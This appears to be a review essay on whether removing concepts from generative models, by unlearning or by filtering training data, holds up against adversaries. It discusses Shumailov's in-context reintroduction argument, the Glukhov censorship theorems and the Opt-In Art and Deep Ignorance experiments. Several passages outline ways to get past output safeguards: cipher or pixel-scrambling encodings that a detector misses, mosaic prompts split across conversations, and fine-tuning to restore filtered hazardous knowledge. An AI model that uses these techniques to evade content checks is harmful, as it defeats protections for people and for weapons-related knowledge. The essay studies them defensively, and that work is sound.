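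Shumailov and colleagues make the argument about language models, with tigers as the forbidden concept. They call basic facts "axioms" and the concepts built from them "theorems". A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. Deleting "tiger" leaves its parts in place, because the same parts are needed for cats and zebras, so a user can reintroduce the concept by defining a tiger in the prompt. The argument relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a description. Shumailov and colleagues report no experiments.

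Bogen and colleagues describe a similar problem for privacy. Suppose a developer deletes one person's records but keeps those of similar people. A user who enters that person's address and age may still get a good guess about the person's health, because the model has learned how such details relate to health.

Shumailov and colleagues also claim that no unlearning method can remove knowledge better than never training on it. This is true if the aim is to match retraining, but not if the aim is ε-robust removal. The ideal minimal edit lowers the probability of every picture in which the detector finds a zebra, whatever the prompt, without affecting pictures of plain horses or striped shirts. An edited model could treat "white horse with black stripes" as a special case, which a model never trained on zebras can't do, but it would have to keep some information about what zebras look like.

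### Combinations that training left out

The second premise has decent support for image models. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) introduced ways to join several descriptions with "and" or "not" during generation, without further training, and produced combinations absent from the model's training data. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) mentions the well-known example of an avocado-shaped chair, but warns that a model can fail to produce such a combination if its text encoder doesn't keep the two concepts separate.

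*Position* (2026) measured how often such combinations appear, using celebrity portraits. Each model trained on 4,000 pictures of people with a certain hair colour and no glasses, plus a varying number of people with glasses and different hair. No training picture showed glasses with the first hair colour. With 64 pictures of people in glasses, the models produced this missing combination about 10% of the time. With 250, the rate exceeded 25% in one of the tests. An edit that matched the model trained with 64 such pictures therefore could not achieve an ε much below 10% for this combination.

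These tests cover two simple attributes, both of which the model has seen separately. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) lists as a limitation that its own experiments test only new combinations of familiar parts. It suggests that, for a large model, many things that seem new may also be combinations of familiar parts, because its training has covered so many. A zebra is probably one example, but a particular cartoon character may have a dozen details that all have to be right at once.

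### Judging by meaning

When an adversary describes a concept without naming it, the developer has to judge by meaning. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no method can do this reliably for language models. Their argument starts from Rice's theorem, a 1950s result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Language models can write programs, so no checker can always tell whether what they write is harmful. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised machines with unlimited memory.

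The next theorem covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that a rule forbidding a text must also forbid every encoded version the user can decode, and that the model can apply any code the user specifies. If a rule allows some texts and forbids others, one can pair equal numbers of each to make a code in which each allowed text stands for a forbidden one. Since a user might have that code, the rule must also forbid those allowed texts, which is a contradiction. The only consistent rules therefore allow everything or forbid everything.

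The proof is correct, but it allows codes that give the user no new information. If someone's codebook uses "good morning" to stand for a forbidden recipe, the codebook already contains the recipe, so its owner learns nothing from the model. The practical danger comes from short, general codes, such as ciphers, which a user can apply to texts they have never seen. Glukhov and colleagues expect real attackers to use codes of this kind.

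For images, the theorem is more useful for showing what the detector can miss than for limiting ε. If a model drew a horse with its pixels scrambled by a known rule, the detector would find no horse, so ε could be zero even though the user could unscramble the picture. Ordinary image generators don't follow instructions to scramble pixels, but an assistant that can also run code on its pictures might.

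Glukhov and colleagues also describe mosaic prompts, in which a user requests harmless parts in separate conversations and then assembles them. For example, someone could ask for a horse in one picture and a striped hide in another, then combine them in a photo editor. A guarantee about single pictures does not cover this. In the extreme case, a language model limited to two replies could still reveal a forbidden text one bit at a time, if it can work out the text and follow instructions.

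They admit, though, that the user has to know how the parts fit together. A user who gets a model to print single letters and arranges them into a forbidden text must already have the text.

### Painting without paintings

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image model on data containing almost no art. They started with a large collection of captioned photographs and discarded those whose captions mentioned art or whose content CLIP rated as similar to art, which left 9.11 million. In a random sample of 10,000, one of the researchers found 71 images containing some kind of art, compared with 315 before filtering. Of the 71, 38 showed sculptures, three showed drawings and none showed a painting. Finding no paintings in 10,000 images is still compatible with up to about 2,700 in the whole set. They also replaced CLIP's text encoder with BERT, which was trained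 only on text.

They then picked 17 artists and gathered 9 to 50 paintings by each. For each artist, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for 1,000 steps. One part of the training loss teaches the style, and another penalises changes to pictures whose prompts don't ask for it.

The adapted model scored 0.34 for similarity to the artists' styles, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. In a user study, 76.2% of participants preferred the adapted model's version of the style. Earlier exposure to art still helped. StyleAligned, which copies the style of a reference picture, scored 0.47 on Stable Diffusion, and participants chose the adapted model over it only 31.5% of the time. Alan Kenny, a painter who gave permission to use 11 of his works, found the results "compositionally" weak but thought people would recognise them as his.

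An adapter changes the weights, which a chosen-input adversary can't do. Methods that changed only the input did much worse. Textual inversion keeps the network fixed and searches for a made-up word's embedding that makes the model reproduce example pictures. Given Van Gogh's paintings, it worked on Stable Diffusion but failed on the model trained on photographs. Ren and colleagues also tried two methods that take a single reference picture and require no training. The table gives the style scores, averaged over five artists.

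| Method | Trained on photographs | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| StyleAligned | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| StyleID | 0.11 | 0.29 |

The comparison isn't quite fair, since the adapter learned from about 15 paintings per artist and the other methods had only one. Still, it seems to have been hard to make the model trained on photographs produce a painter's style through its inputs. This is evidence against the broadest reading of Shumailov and colleagues' argument, which is that a prompt can bring back anything that was deleted.

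The experiment also provides a baseline that several tests of edited models lacked. A model trained on almost no paintings learned a style in 1,000 fine-tuning steps, so quick recovery by fine-tuning is weak evidence that a style survived an edit. Recovery with a chosen embedding is better evidence, because the same kind of search failed on a model that had never learned the style. But Ren and colleagues report the failed search for only one artist, and their model differs from Stable Diffusion in its text encoder and the size of its training set.

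### Language models trained on filtered text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep language models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, then measured this knowledge with a public set of exam questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for it. Their stricter filter dropped every document with two or more terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final one. Scores on general knowledge didn't noticeably drop.

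On the stand-in questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing when they rated each answer separately. This format is more reliable than showing all four options together, because a model that sees all four can get 46% of the original questions right by always picking the longest.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, which took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose safeguards were added after training. The researchers say this is still not much fine-tuning in absolute terms, and that an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good text. The benchmark and the accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make.

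A painter's style came back far more easily, with about 22 paintings and 1,000 steps, possibly because a style depends on general features such as colour and texture, which photographs also have. When Ren and colleagues traced which training images had most influenced a picture in the style of Matisse, the top matches were photographs. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works well for precise facts, which come from a small share of the documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which need no particular facts. The two experiments measure such different things that this explanation is only a guess.

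Filtering was a much weaker safeguard when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the filtered models each question with and without the abstract. The models answered well when they had the abstract. This confirms that a model can use information it never trained on, but the questions were designed to be easy for anyone who had the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a model can look something up with a search tool, a person could probably use the same tool directly.

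Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own activations when it processes harmful text, did better here. Filtered models with this extra training resisted answering even when the abstract was in the prompt. Training a model to react to a concept therefore helped block it when the prompt supplied it, and retraining without the data can't teach that reaction. None of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstract, but an adversary who only chooses inputs can't fine-tune the model. The test used ordinary questions, so it doesn't show how well circuit breaking would withstand prompts optimised to defeat it.

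*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters medical knowledge out of training data by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and both token and document filtering became more effective as training compute grew. So the larger models in these tests didn't make up for the filter by working out the missing facts. But larger models tend to be better at using information in a prompt, which these exams don't test.

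### How much a prompt can carry

A dozen words are enough to describe a zebra, but not a particular person's face. Concepts that depend on many specific details should therefore be harder to produce by prompting after a model is retrained without them. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) includes a test of this with a harmless concept, the cat-like Pokémon Sprigatito. When the training data contained no pictures of Sprigatito, the testers couldn't produce one by prompting, but they could after fine-tuning the model. The paper concludes that filtering offers limited protection if a company keeps the weights private and none if it publishes them.

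None of these papers proves a limit on what a prompt can restore, but a counting argument gives one. Suppose that a character could have had any of N equally likely designs, that the training data contains no information about which one is real, and that the detector never accepts one picture as two different designs. For any single prompt, the probabilities of the N designs add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/ε of them can be above ε. If there are 2^b possible prompts, then fewer than

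2^b / ε

designs are within reach of any prompt at all. Stable Diffusion's 75 tokens hold about 1,169 bits. If it takes 1,200 bits to specify the design, then at ε = 1% fewer than one design in ten million is reachable. For nearly all designs, retraining would achieve ε-robust removal against every possible text prompt, without any assumption about the network's smoothness.

But real detectors need far less detail than that. 33 bits are enough to single out any one of the world's roughly eight billion people, and a prompt can hold 35 times as many. The count therefore can't rule out a prompt that produces a given face.

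Suppose a face recogniser accepts one random portrait in a million as a certain woman. A model that was never trained on images of her will then produce an accepted portrait by accident at the same rate. If a user adds a detail that is true of her and of half of all faces, and the model follows it exactly, the rate doubles. Fourteen such independent details would raise it above 1%. She is protected because people have few words for the exact shape of a nose, and because image models may not follow such words precisely. The failed attempts to prompt for Sprigatito suggest that this protection can be real, but it could weaken as models get better at following detailed descriptions.

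The protection is weaker against an adversary who can choose more than text. At 16 bits per number, a full embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 holds about 946,000 bits and the starting noise about 262,000, so counting bits gives no useful limit for either. The network may be unable to use all those bits. The failed search for Van Gogh suggests this, but it adjusted only the embedding of one made-up word. An adversary who can submit a picture can submit a picture of the woman.

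Language models accept much longer prompts, but what they can learn from them is limited. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* proves that a transformer with fixed weights can take in only a bounded amount of new information from its prompt, however long the prompt is, and that the number of separate items it can memorise grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that a single-layer transformer, under certain conditions on its weights, can learn some data through fine-tuning that prompts can't teach it. Neither theorem identifies which real concepts lie beyond these limits, and a biology abstract was well within them for the models O'Brien and colleagues trained.
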